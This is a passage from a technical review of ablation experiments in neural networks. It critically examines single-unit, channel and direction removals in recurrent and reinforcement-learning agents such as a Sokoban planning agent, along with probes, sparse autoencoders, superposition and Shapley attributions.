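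Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a successful prediction, on the grounds that the cells in that network had similar responses. Their own figures make this doubtful:

| Network | Spread of responses to the jump | Damage from removing one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.58 | Greater for strong responders |
| Proteins | 0.54 | About equal for all cells |
| Stock prices | 0.16 | Greater at the extremes |
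| Carbon dioxide | 0.12 | Greater for strong responders |

The responses in the protein network varied almost as much as those in the digit network, so by the same reasoning the damage should have been unequal. An isolated cell's response also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that cell's output.

Even the finding of equal damage is uncertain, because Hasani and colleagues plotted a moving average over cells with neighbouring ranks, which would flatten the effect of one very important cell among many unimportant ones. They also don't give the replacement value or say whether they removed the hidden state, the cell state or both.

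They retrained the networks with 32 to 320 cells and found that the average swing in response to the sine wave shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of cells. This suggests that removing one cell from a wider network would usually do less damage, though they did not test removal at these other sizes.

### Robot arms with an LSTM

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) studied recurrent agents that moved a simulated robot arm, either Fetch or Jaco, to a target they saw through a camera. Some agents trained with domain randomisation, which changes the colours and textures of the scene at every step so that the agent learns to cope with unfamiliar visuals. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, an LSTM and an output layer.

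Dai and colleagues zeroed the channels of the convolutional layers one at a time and measured how many targets the agent still reached within 20 steps. They did not remove single units from the LSTM, so these results concern vision, not memory. The removals barely affected the Fetch agents. Their effects on the Jaco agents varied, and a few channels in the first layer were very important. Some removals improved performance, but only when the agent was already doing poorly.

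One first-layer channel in a Jaco agent looked dead. When Dai and colleagues searched for an image that would activate it strongly, the result was almost black. Yet zeroing it lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%. (They don't explain the 81%, which is well below this type of agent's average of 99% on ordinary visuals.)

They tested the LSTM only as a whole, by holding its hidden and cell states at their average values. The success rates, before and after, were:

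| Agent | Trained on fixed visuals | Trained with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 100% → 98.8% | 98.3% → 65.8% |
| Fetch, camera and joint readings | 100% → 99.0% | 99.7% → 83.8% |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5% → 91.9% | 65.0% → 42.2% |
| Jaco, camera and joint readings | 99.5% → 94.3% | 99.1% → 74.6% |

All the agents had the same basic architecture and were tested with the same ordinary visuals, but those trained with domain randomisation depended far more on their memory. A unit's importance can therefore depend on how the agent was trained as well as on the task.

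In a second test, however, resetting the LSTM's weights to their random starting values did little harm to nearly all the agents. Apparently they needed a memory that changed from step to step, but training that memory had helped them little. Removing single LSTM units might have shown whether the agents relied mainly on a few of them.

### Blocks of units in control policies

Two studies from one research group removed blocks of units from networks without memory. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, used a robot that guides a metal loop along a wire without letting the two touch. They divided one layer of its network into ten groups, zeroed the weights and biases of one group at a time, and compared the movements the network chose for 24 still images. The network had learned by acting, but this test included no live runs.

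Removing only a few of the groups changed the movement by much, and no single removal destroyed the network's ability to make a given movement. Removing a group shifted the output in the same direction whatever the image. Lillian and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, with some groups responsible for moving left and others for moving right. But zeroing a group that added a constant to every movement would produce the same result. Replacing the group's activations with their means would have distinguished between these explanations.

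They also trained the network five times and clustered the 50 groups by the effect of removing each one. Six clusters fitted best, and each contained groups from at least four of the five networks. This is weaker evidence of shared structure than it sounds, because the clusters were only loosely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison also used just two outputs, sideways movement and rotation, so some groups from different networks would probably have similar effects even without shared structure.

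Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, ran live tests on three simulated control tasks. In one, the agent moves a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. The policy had a layer of 400 units followed by a layer of 300. They zeroed a block of neighbouring units for a whole episode at a time and measured the total reward.

In the swing-up task, removing 20 units from the first layer usually made little difference. Removing units 100–119 or units 270–289, however, caused the agent to fail. To explain this, Meyes and colleagues calculated how closely each unit's activity followed the agent's actions. With units 100–119 missing, the correlations were high on average and varied widely. With units 270–289 missing, both the average and the variation were low. (Elsewhere in the paper, they describe both removals as raising the correlations.)

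These correlations don't show that units 270–289 lacked a clear link to the actions. Meyes and colleagues measured them in the units that remained after 270–289 were removed, while the damaged agent was failing. An agent that never balances the pole makes different movements, which could change the correlations by itself. Testing for a link would require comparing the activity of units 270–289 with the actions in the intact agent.

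The blocks overlapped, so the results give some information about single units. Each block started ten units after the previous one, so units 100–109 were also in the block 90–109, and units 110–119 were also in the block 110–129. If the agent coped with losing each of those blocks, no single unit among 100–119 is likely to explain the failure. Meyes and colleagues don't list the result for every block, but they report that the reward stayed near normal after almost all the removals that left the correlations near normal.

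In a simpler task, where the pole started upright, the agent could lose 120 of the 400 first-layer units without any fall in reward. In the swing-up tasks, some removals raised the reward. Meyes and colleagues suggest certain units may compete with each other, so removing one side helps.

### Eight neurons in a driving network

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, came closest to a full test of single memory units in an agent. They compared several small networks, including LSTMs, on three control tasks, but removed neurons from only one type, a sparsely connected recurrent network called a neural circuit policy (NCP). The NCP drove a simulated car using camera images, and its eight command neurons passed signals to two output neurons that controlled steering and speed.

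Wang and colleagues first tried to explain each command neuron by fitting a decision tree that predicted its activity from facts such as the car's speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. The trees for neurons 3 and 4 depended mostly on speed, and the method found no useful rule for neuron 7. They suspected that these three neurons were unnecessary for staying in the lane.

They then removed each neuron in turn and let the network drive the car. The score is the share of the route the car covered without crashing, over 100 runs of about ten seconds each. The intact network scored 1.00.

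| Neuron removed | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing any of the other five led to an early crash. If Wang and colleagues chose the three neurons they expected to be irrelevant before seeing these scores, this is a good result for the decision trees, since there are 56 ways to choose three neurons out of eight. But this is only one trained network, and a neuron without a rule won't always be irrelevant, because the trees used only the current state of the car and could miss a neuron that held useful information about earlier frames.

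A network without recurrence also scored 1.00 on this task, so staying in the lane apparently doesn't require memory. The table therefore doesn't show that the five important neurons mattered because of their memory. They may simply have passed on information from the current image. Removing only their recurrent connections would be a better test of memory.

The results also might not apply to LSTMs. Each output neuron in the NCP has only four incoming connections, so signals have few other routes to it when one command neuron is removed. An LSTM with eight units drove just as well, but Wang and colleagues found that its driving behaviours were less clearly tied to single neurons. Removing one of its units might well affect its driving less.

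### Active neurons that don't matter, and one that does

Among studies from 2025 or later, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) offers the clearest example of a mismatch between what a neuron seems to represent and the effect of removing it. The agents played Atari games using networks without recurrence, which took the last four frames together as input. Norton gave the convolutional layers random weights and trained only the later layers. In one Pong agent, just three of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer remained active.

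Two of the three, neurons 42 and 47, had clearly different activity before different moves. Norton measured this with the Fisher ratio, which compares how much a neuron's activity differs between moves with how much it varies within each move. Their ratios were 0.724 and 0.801. Neuron 54's ratio was only 0.014, but its activity correlated at 0.516 with the network's estimate of future reward. Norton concludes that neuron 54 represents value instead of distinguishing between actions.

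Zeroing neuron 54 lowered the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21. Norton attributes the drop to the same neurons serving both the policy and the value estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because a trained agent of this kind doesn't use its value estimate to choose moves. Zeroing neuron 54 must have changed the agent's actions for the score to fall.

Removing a neuron can change the agent's moves even if the neuron's activation doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the agent goes up when $h_1 - h_2$ is positive and down when it is negative. If $h_1$ is 7 before upward moves and 3 before downward ones, while $h_2$ is always 5, the Fisher ratio of $h_2$ is zero. But setting $h_2$ to zero makes the agent go up every time. Neuron 54 could work like $h_2$, or it could matter only in combination with the other two neurons. Setting it to its mean would help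 distinguish these possibilities.

For active neurons that don't affect the agent's actions, Norton's results on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, are a better example. Two agents trained under the same conditions looked much alike until Norton removed all their active neurons in the first trained layer:

| Agent | Active neurons | Intact score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
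| Seed 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |

An agent can get about 65% of the best possible score in Freeway by pressing "up" on every frame. The first agent evidently learned to do something like this, with the preference for "up" built into its later layers. Its four neurons were active, but its play didn't depend on them.

### Recurrent networks since 2025

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the newest work on single recurrent neurons, uses a more careful design to isolate memory. The researchers silenced each neuron of a recurrent network that decides where to stop along a track. They set the neuron's recurrent outputs to zero for a whole trial but left its connections to the output layer intact. They also fed the network precomputed inputs, so its decisions couldn't change what it received next.

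Any effect must therefore come from the neuron's influence on other recurrent neurons. An experimenter could do the same with a top-layer channel of the Sokoban agent by cutting its connections to the ConvLSTM layers while leaving its connection to the action head intact. Zeroing the whole hidden map mixes the channel's effect through the ConvLSTM layers with its direct effect on the action head.

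The researchers measured how far the peak in stopping probability moved along the track. This is easier to interpret than a fall in reward because it shows which decision changed and by how much. But it can miss some effects. If silencing a neuron halved the probability of stopping everywhere, the peak would not move and the neuron would appear to have no effect.

Other recent work suggests that the important part of a memory may not be a single unit. In their study of recurrent policies, Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, to find directions in the memory, which are weighted combinations of units. An agent starting a task with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle into a successful routine. Giving it the memory of an agent that had already settled reduced this to about 50 steps.

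They then randomised parts of the transferred memory. The agent still needed about 50 steps when they kept only the most strongly correlated directions, but went back to about 250 when they randomised those directions and kept everything else. These directions were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the head start. Each direction can involve many units, though, so removing those units one at a time might have only small effects.

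Removals are coarser in agents that use spiking networks, a newer kind of recurrent network whose units build up a charge and then fire. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), removing the charge that units carry from one moment to the next lowered the success rate by 0.447 on average, the largest effect in the study. But changing the units' temperature, a setting that stores nothing about the environment, lowered it by 0.408. Disrupting how the units operate can evidently do nearly as much damage as deleting what they store, so the 0.447 drop alone isn't a good measure of how much the agents rely on memory.

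State-space models are another recent alternative to LSTMs. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) intervenes on groups of activations in Mamba, a state-space language model, but doesn't isolate single channels or study an agent.

*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) is relevant to the difference between removing units after training and training without them. Its agents judged the direction of noisy motion. Both the recurrent agents and those trained without an LSTM behaved much like monkeys, but they used different internal mechanisms.

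*Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) tested the effect of timing by removing a fraction of a control network before, during or after learning. The network recovered in all three cases on two simple tasks. When the removal came before learning, the network learned a policy that didn't involve the missing units. This policy performed the task well but differed considerably from the best policy for the full network.

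### Where the studies agree and disagree

The main removal studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Recurrent? | Acts in an environment? | What they removed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani and colleagues | Yes, LSTM | No | One cell | Prediction error |
| Lillian and colleagues | No | Yes, but tested on still images | A tenth of a layer | Change in movement |
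| Dai and colleagues | Yes, LSTM | Yes | One image channel, or the whole memory | Targets reached |
| Meyes and colleagues | No | Yes | 15 or more units | Total reward |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, NCP | Yes | One command neuron | Distance without a crash |
| Norton | No | Yes | One neuron, or all active ones | Game score |
| *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* | Yes | Decides where to stop, on fixed inputs | One neuron's recurrent outputs | Shift in stopping place |

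In most of these networks, a few units or blocks account for much of the damage from removal, and removing many of the others has little effect. The protein network is the main exception, although the smoothing may have hidden some differences between its cells.

The effect of removing one unit varied widely across these studies. Removing one of eight command neurons usually made the car crash, and removing one of three active neurons lowered the Pong agent's score by 12 points. Removing an image channel hardly affected the Fetch agents, and the pole-balancing agent could lose 120 units. The number of units in use probably explains part of this difference, since small or sparse networks have fewer alternative routes. But networks trained on easier tasks also tolerated more damage. Hasani and colleagues and Norton both varied network size on a fixed task, but neither measured how network size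 changed the damage from removing a single unit.

Results are also mixed on whether researchers can identify the important units without removing them. Researchers used the decision trees to find three unnecessary neurons in the driving network, and in some of the LSTMs, a unit's strong responses predicted that removing it would cause damage. But the seemingly dead image channel and neuron 54 both mattered more than their activity suggested, and the active neurons in one Freeway agent didn't matter at all. Labels and activity patterns are useful for choosing which units to test first, but researchers still have to remove those units to learn whether they matter.

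Most of these studies measured success or reward, so, like the solve rate in Sokoban, they could have missed changes in individual actions.

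## When a channel can count as a separate cause

Suppose an experimenter zeroes one channel and the Sokoban agent goes up instead of left. It is tempting to conclude that the channel caused the left move, but this relies on four assumptions:

- The channel is a natural unit of the computation, not an arbitrary slice through several mechanisms.
- It has one role.
- Its role is the same at every tick and in every situation.
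- The experimenter can change it while the rest of the network stays as it was.

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term decomposability for roughly the first two assumptions, and notes that both the analysis of single neurons and the tracing of circuits benefit from it. Each assumption can fail while the others hold. For example, a channel with two roles can still be a cause of the left move, but removing it measures the effects of both roles together.

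### Why the gates favour single channels

The Sokoban agent's encoder contains no natural units. Its two convolutions have no nonlinear function between or after them, and the gates then take weighted sums of its output. Let $e$ be the encoder's 32 values at one square and $W$ the weights with which the gates read them. For any invertible 32×32 matrix $M$,

$$We = (WM^{-1})(Me).$$

We could therefore replace every encoder channel with a mixture of all 32, adjust the gates' weights to compensate, and get a network that makes exactly the same moves. Removing encoder channel 5 would have different effects in the two networks, even though they compute the same function. Taufeeque and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the encoder's kernels by those of a gate, which gives one 9×9 kernel from the image to each gate channel. The matrix $M$ cancels out of this product.

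*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of units like the encoder's channels a non-privileged basis. A basis is privileged if something in the architecture makes its directions special, usually a function that acts on each unit separately. (Other parts of the design may matter too. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisers, initialisers and optimisers among the things that can single out directions, so even the encoder's channels might not be completely arbitrary in practice.)

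The LSTM's memory has a privileged basis because its gates and its $\tanh$ act on each channel separately. For two cell-state channels with the values $(2, 0)$, $\tanh$ gives $(0.96, 0)$. If the network stored the same content rotated by 45°, as $(1.41, 1.41)$, $\tanh$ would give $(0.89, 0.89)$. Rotating that back gives $(1.26, 0)$ instead of $(0.96, 0)$, so the rotated memory is not equivalent to the original.

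The forget gate is a more practical reason to keep features in separate channels. It multiplies each channel's old value by a separate number, so the network can easily erase a left push and keep a down push if they are in different channels. If $c_1 + c_2$ represented the left push and $c_1 - c_2$ the down push, erasing only the left push would require changing $c_1$ to $(c_1 - c_2)/2$. The forget gate can't do this because it can't add the value of $c_2$ to $c_1$. The network would have to correct $c_1$ through the new content it adds.

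Reordering the channels does not change the agent's behavior. Neither does flipping the sign of a cell-state channel, provided that its candidate and output-gate weights flip too, so it is unsurprising that some of this agent's channels mark planned moves with negative values.

All this shows only that single channels are convenient for the network. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether training responds to such incentives. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, using activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along single neurons. One network had 24 neurons in its middle layer and 48 chosen directions. Bird then swept a cone extending about 26° from its axis through the space of activations and counted the activations inside it. After training, but not before, the activations clustered around the chosen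 directions or their opposites rather than around the neurons.

This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, especially since Bird left out the function just before the measured layer, so the clustering had to come from learned weights. But the networks were small and worked on images, and many of the chosen directions had almost no activations near them. Alignment also doesn't prove that each direction has one meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

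Language models provide related evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that control whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. They set every unit outside the set to its mean and checked whether the model kept its preference between the two verb forms. Each MLP block in the model applies an element-wise function to a long list of neurons, then mixes them linearly into an output. To preserve the preference, a set of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than a set of entries from the mixed output. With a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it.

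In the Sokoban agent, the hidden maps correspond to the neurons because an element-wise operation produces them directly, and the encoder's channels correspond to the mixed output. However, an effect from 200 neurons acting together does not show that one neuron acts as a separate cause.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, take a less favourable view of channels in a maze-solving agent, concluding that the standard channels are "not an informative basis". Their network multiplies the outputs of two convolutions instead of using an ordinary activation function. For each output they analysed, the number of nonzero eigenvalues shows how many separate patterns contribute to it. Single channels had only two, whereas a direction spanning many channels had more.

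This doesn't follow. If $u$ and $v$ are a channel's two lists of weights and $x$ is its input, the channel computes

$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = x^{\top}\,\tfrac12\left(uv^{\top}+vu^{\top}\right)x.$$

A matrix made from two vectors in this way has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the network has learned. Other results in the study are better evidence for directions. For a probe that detects cheese at one square, it took 16 combinations of channels to account for 90% of the variation in the probe's weights. The agent still solved nearly all the test mazes when Oozeer and colleagues kept only one direction per move in its fully connected layer.

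### One channel, a probe or a sparse autoencoder

If the Sokoban agent spread the next move over many channels, a probe that combines them should predict it better than any single channel. Taufeeque and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and added a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list of learned features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In this case, it rewrote the 32 hidden values at each square of the top layer, with eight features active at a time. The F1 scores for predicting the agent's next move were:

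| Next move | Channel | Single channel | Trained probe | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L2H29 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 84.1 |
| Down | L2H8 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Left | L2H27 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| Right | L2H3 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 85.8 |

On average, the single channels scored 5.9 points higher than the SAE features and about 0.9 points lower than the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that combining channels with a probe brings no improvement. This is slightly too strong for down moves, where the probe gains 3.1 points, but it is right for the other three directions.

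The SAE's low score for left comes from missed moves. When its feature was active, the agent went left 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the channel. But the feature detected only 63.2% of left moves, while the channel detected 84.6%.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the SAE to find interpretable features, and it led them to the next-action channels. They found three more interpretable features in it, for targets, unsolved squares and solved squares, and single channels represented these about as well too. This strongly supports the assumption that channels are natural units, at least in the top layer. However, these are favourable cases. The action head needs the next move at every step, so we would expect the network to represent it clearly. The comparison doesn't cover the 21 channels that nobody could label. It also measures prediction, so it doesn't establish that removing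 L2H29 would stop the agent from going up.

L2H7, a channel in the same comparison, has two meanings. It is positive at boxes and targets that the agent still has to deal with (F1 92.8) and negative at targets that already have a box (F1 93.0). Zeroing the channel removes both signals, but an experimenter could remove only one by zeroing just the positive or just the negative values.

### The two roles of L2H27

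L2H27 predicts left moves better than any other single channel, but its role changes within a step. At the first tick, it responds to the agent's position and is negative at the agent's square and positive at squares above and to the left, even when the agent is about to make some other move. It signals "left" only at the last tick.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this pattern to the forget gates of all four grid next-action channels, where it gives extra weight to the agent's square, so it is useful for every move. If zeroing L2H27 at all three ticks stops the agent from going left, either loss could be the reason.

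Testing the ticks separately, on left moves and on other moves, would help to distinguish them. The wiring suggests these results:

| When L2H27 is zeroed | Agent was about to go left | Agent was about to go up |
|---|---|---|
| First tick only | Weaker marking of the agent's square | Weaker marking of the agent's square |
| Last tick only | No "left" signal for the action head | Little change to this move |
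| All three ticks | Both effects | Mainly weaker marking of the agent's square |

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Suppose that zeroing the channel at all three ticks changed 90% of left moves and 30% of up moves. The 30% would roughly estimate how much the position signal matters, so it would be a mistake to attribute the full 90% to the "left" signal. In a live run, the experimenter should also restore the map after the action head reads it, because the network reads the last-tick map again at the start of the next step.

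A channel's role can also differ between squares of the board. According to the informal notes by Taufeeque and colleagues, L1H9 marks the agent's future positions, but its values at the outer walls rise steadily as the level goes on, apparently tracking time. In L2H25, one square stays at a constant negative value for the first half of an episode and then rises. The notes suggest that this square tracks either time or expected reward.

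This makes it harder to interpret the remark that ablating L1H9 led to slightly longer solutions, because the ablation may have removed a clock as well as part of a plan. Zeroing the outer ring and the playable squares in separate runs would show which removal lengthened the solutions.

Other channels combine several meanings at the same square. L1H8, for instance, responds negatively to upcoming down pushes and positively to upcoming up pushes and the agent's own down moves. Removing it could affect any of these three signals, and many of the 29 combined channels could have the same problem.

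### When features share channels

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several.

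Suppose two channels have to represent three features, with these directions:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Later layers detect a feature by multiplying the two channel values by the entries of its direction, adding the results, and ignoring the total if it is negative. When only $A$ is present, the total is 1 for $A$ and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network detects only $A$. When $A$ and $B$ are both present, their totals each fall to 0.5. Sharing channels causes this interference, which stays small if the features rarely occur together.

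Removing a single channel has a confusing effect here:

| Feature present | Intact | Channel 1 zeroed | Channel 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $A$: 1 | Nothing | $A$: 1 |
| $B$ | $B$: 1 | $B$: 0.75 | $B$: 0.25, $C$: 0.25 |
| $C$ | $C$: 1 | $C$: 0.75 | $B$: 0.25, $C$: 0.25 |

Zeroing the first channel deletes $A$ and weakens the other two features. Zeroing the second leaves $A$ intact but makes $B$ and $C$ indistinguishable. If $B$ meant "push left" and $C$ meant "push down", the agent might then confuse the two directions. Calling the second channel "the left channel" or "the down channel" would not explain this confusion.

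Removing a direction instead of a channel doesn't fully solve the problem. Deleting everything along $B$ lowers the total for $A$ from 1 to 0.75, even when $B$ is absent, because the two directions overlap. Under superposition, removing a direction this way always affects more than one feature.

It isn't clear how much superposition there is in the Sokoban agent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. The next-action channels, which the network uses at every step, fit this pattern. The mixed channels don't by themselves show superposition, because units can have several meanings for other reasons (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). L1H20, for example, responds to upcoming box moves in any direction, but it may just represent the fact that a box will soon move from that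 square.

### A maze agent whose goals share channels

A maze-solving agent that researchers examined in 2026 shows another way for goals to share channels. In the game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. It has no memory, and its network has five convolutional layers. An obvious solution would have been to use a separate channel for each object.

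In one experiment, the agent followed the same path four times, with a different object at the end each time. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded in all four runs, and their average values rose and fell almost in parallel (correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in two layers). The runs differed mainly in the overall level of activation. But some channels in the first layer detected particular objects, so whether channels are specialised can depend on the layer.

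Next, the researchers built a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object. It normally took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every number in the last convolutional layer, it took the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The researchers acknowledge that these large, artificial changes may not work through the mechanism the agent normally uses.

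In this agent, strongly negative activations mark the regions it still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. Zeroing the activations in three arms of the maze sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. The researchers narrowed this effect down to 13 of the layer's 32 channels, which together could reliably keep the agent out of a region, whatever object was there. Leaving one channel out of the set lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

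In this network, zero marks a region as finished, so it is not a neutral value. Zeroing one of these channels might make the agent ignore the blue key, but it would affect the red key in the same way if the keys changed places. An experimenter who tested only the first arrangement could mistake the channel for a blue-key channel.

Superposition doesn't seem to explain the sharing, because sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layers had channels also failed to separate the objects. The results come from one small network in one game, mostly at one point in its training, so they show that goals can share channels but not that this is common. Mini and colleagues had found 11 channels that tracked the cheese in their maze agent, but that agent had only one goal to represent.

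### Editing directions across channels

If features don't line up with channels, the experimenter can intervene on a direction $p$ that spans many of them. The simplest way to remove it is

$$h' = h - \frac{p\cdot h}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p,$$

which makes $p\cdot h'$ zero and leaves everything at right angles to $p$ unchanged. Zeroing one channel is the special case in which $p$ has a single nonzero entry.

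Bush and colleagues intervened on their own Sokoban agent by adding directions instead of removing them. Their agent-movement and box-movement probes each sort squares into five classes: the four movement directions and "never". Each class has 32 weights, $w$, one per channel of a layer. To make the agent treat a square as belonging to a class, Bush and colleagues added that class's $w$ to the 32 cell-state values at the square.

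The test used levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally chose the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. The intervention added the "never" direction along the short route at every step. It also added the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Random directions of similar size served as a control.

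| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions control the agent's route, but random directions also succeeded surprisingly often. In some cases, the success rates of random probes had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. The agent had only two sensible routes, so almost anything that disrupted the short one could push it onto the long one. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" part, success fell much more for agent paths than for box routes. Edits that were too strong also lowered success, probably because they put the network into unfamiliar states.

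In another test, the probe edits were meant to help the agent instead of misleading it. The test used 200 levels built so that the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these without extra thinking time, but the probe edits let it solve some. This improvement is hard to explain as a side effect of disruption, although here too the comparison with random directions matters. In the second layer, editing the agent's planned path worked well, while editing the box's planned route worked no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box edit was much more successful than the agent edit. So even a direction with a clear label can have different effects in different layers.

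These experiments show that the directions are enough to change the route, but not that the agent needs all 32 channels or that single channels would have worked less well. Most of the effect could have come from two or three channels with large weights.

### Do probes pick the wrong channels?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a representation that is predictive rather than causal. They say a probe gives weight to the path channels but also to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their view, this is why editing the channels they had labelled changed the agent's moves more often than probe edits did.

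Suppose, for example, that channel 1 controls the move, and channel 2 is a cleaner copy of channel 1 that nothing else in the network reads. A probe trained only to predict the move might give them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.29 to channel 1 and 1.18 to channel 2, so most of the change goes to the channel that has no effect. Removing the probe's direction has the same problem. If both channels start at 1, the removal leaves channel 1 at 0.71, and the agent may well make the same move as before. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the plan.

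The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The advantage of channel edits was large for agent movement and small for box movement, and Taufeeque and colleagues did not identify the misleading channels or test what happens without them. It would support their explanation if a probe edit worked better after the probe's weights on the suspected channels were set to zero. Their comparison used probes on their own network, so it doesn't show that the probes of Bush and colleagues had the same fault.

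Hand-made labels can have this fault too. Taufeeque and colleagues chose theirs by watching which channels matched the agent's later moves, so they were also looking for correlations. Their notes on L0H28 and L1H19, two channels that mark downward pushes, include the query "follower?", presumably because these channels might only copy others. Neither a probe nor a person watching the maps can tell a copy from the original by prediction alone.

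### Keeping the rest as it was

Software makes it easy to change one channel and nothing else at a given instant. That change alters later computation, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count those later changes as part of the channel's effect.

The assumption must mean that everything computed before the removal stays the same, while later computation can respond. Freezing everything else would be too strict. Suppose the experimenter zeroes a channel in the lowest layer and holds the other 95 hidden maps at their values from the intact run. The move can't change, because the action head reads only the top layer. By this test, none of the 64 channels in the lower two layers would count as a cause.

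The agent's response to removing a channel can include effects that have little to do with what the channel represents. L0H9, the short-term channel for right pushes, also suppresses L1H17, its counterpart for down pushes, so removing L0H9 deletes the right push and lets the down push become active too early. If the agent then moves down, the experimenter can repeat the removal while holding L1H17 at its recorded values. If the agent no longer moves down, the loss of suppression on L1H17 explains the move down in the first test.

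A channel is easiest to treat as a separate cause when it is in the top layer at the last tick, because no other channel can respond before the action head reads the map. Even then, changing the channel may give the head a combination of values it rarely or never receives. If the agent was about to go left, zeroing L2H27 leaves all four pooled next-action channels low, although one of them is normally high. Resampling L2H27 from a step on which the agent went up wouldn't help, because its value would be low there too. If the agent stops going left, that is good evidence that the head relied on L2H27, but the move it makes instead may only reflect how the head handles an input in which no channel is clearly highest.

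## Backup channels and joint effects

Testing channels one at a time can miss two that carry the same information, because the agent can still use one when the other is removed. It can also overstate their combined effect. If the agent needs both channels, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so the two individual effects add up to twice the joint effect.

Suppose $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, the replacement value is zero, and the agent goes left whenever the log-odds of left are positive. The table compares three formulas for the log-odds:

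| | $3\max(h_1,h_2)-1$ | $3\min(h_1,h_2)-1$ | $1.5h_1+1.5h_2-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels intact | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either one removed | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both removed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Joint effect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the last column, and only because the table uses log-odds. In that column, removing either channel alone lowers the probability of left from 0.88 to 0.62, a drop of 0.26. Removing both lowers it to 0.27, a drop of 0.61, which is more than the 0.52 the two single drops add up to.

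An LSTM can easily approximate either of the first two columns. Its activation functions flatten out, so $\tanh(2h_1+2h_2)$ is 0.999 with both channels, 0.964 with one and 0 with neither, which is close to the max case. Its gates also multiply values together. If one channel drives a unit's output gate and another drives its cell state, removing either can bring the unit's hidden value close to zero, as in the min case.

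### What Shapley values show and hide

Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of left when only the channels in the set $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of channel $k$ among $n$ channels is

$$
\phi_k=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_k(R)\cup\{k\}\big)-v\big(P_k(R)\big)\Big],
$$

where $R$ runs over all possible orders of the channels and $P_k(R)$ is the set of channels that come before $k$ in that order. In the max case, whichever channel comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5. In the min case, the first adds nothing and the other adds 3, so each gets 1.5 again.

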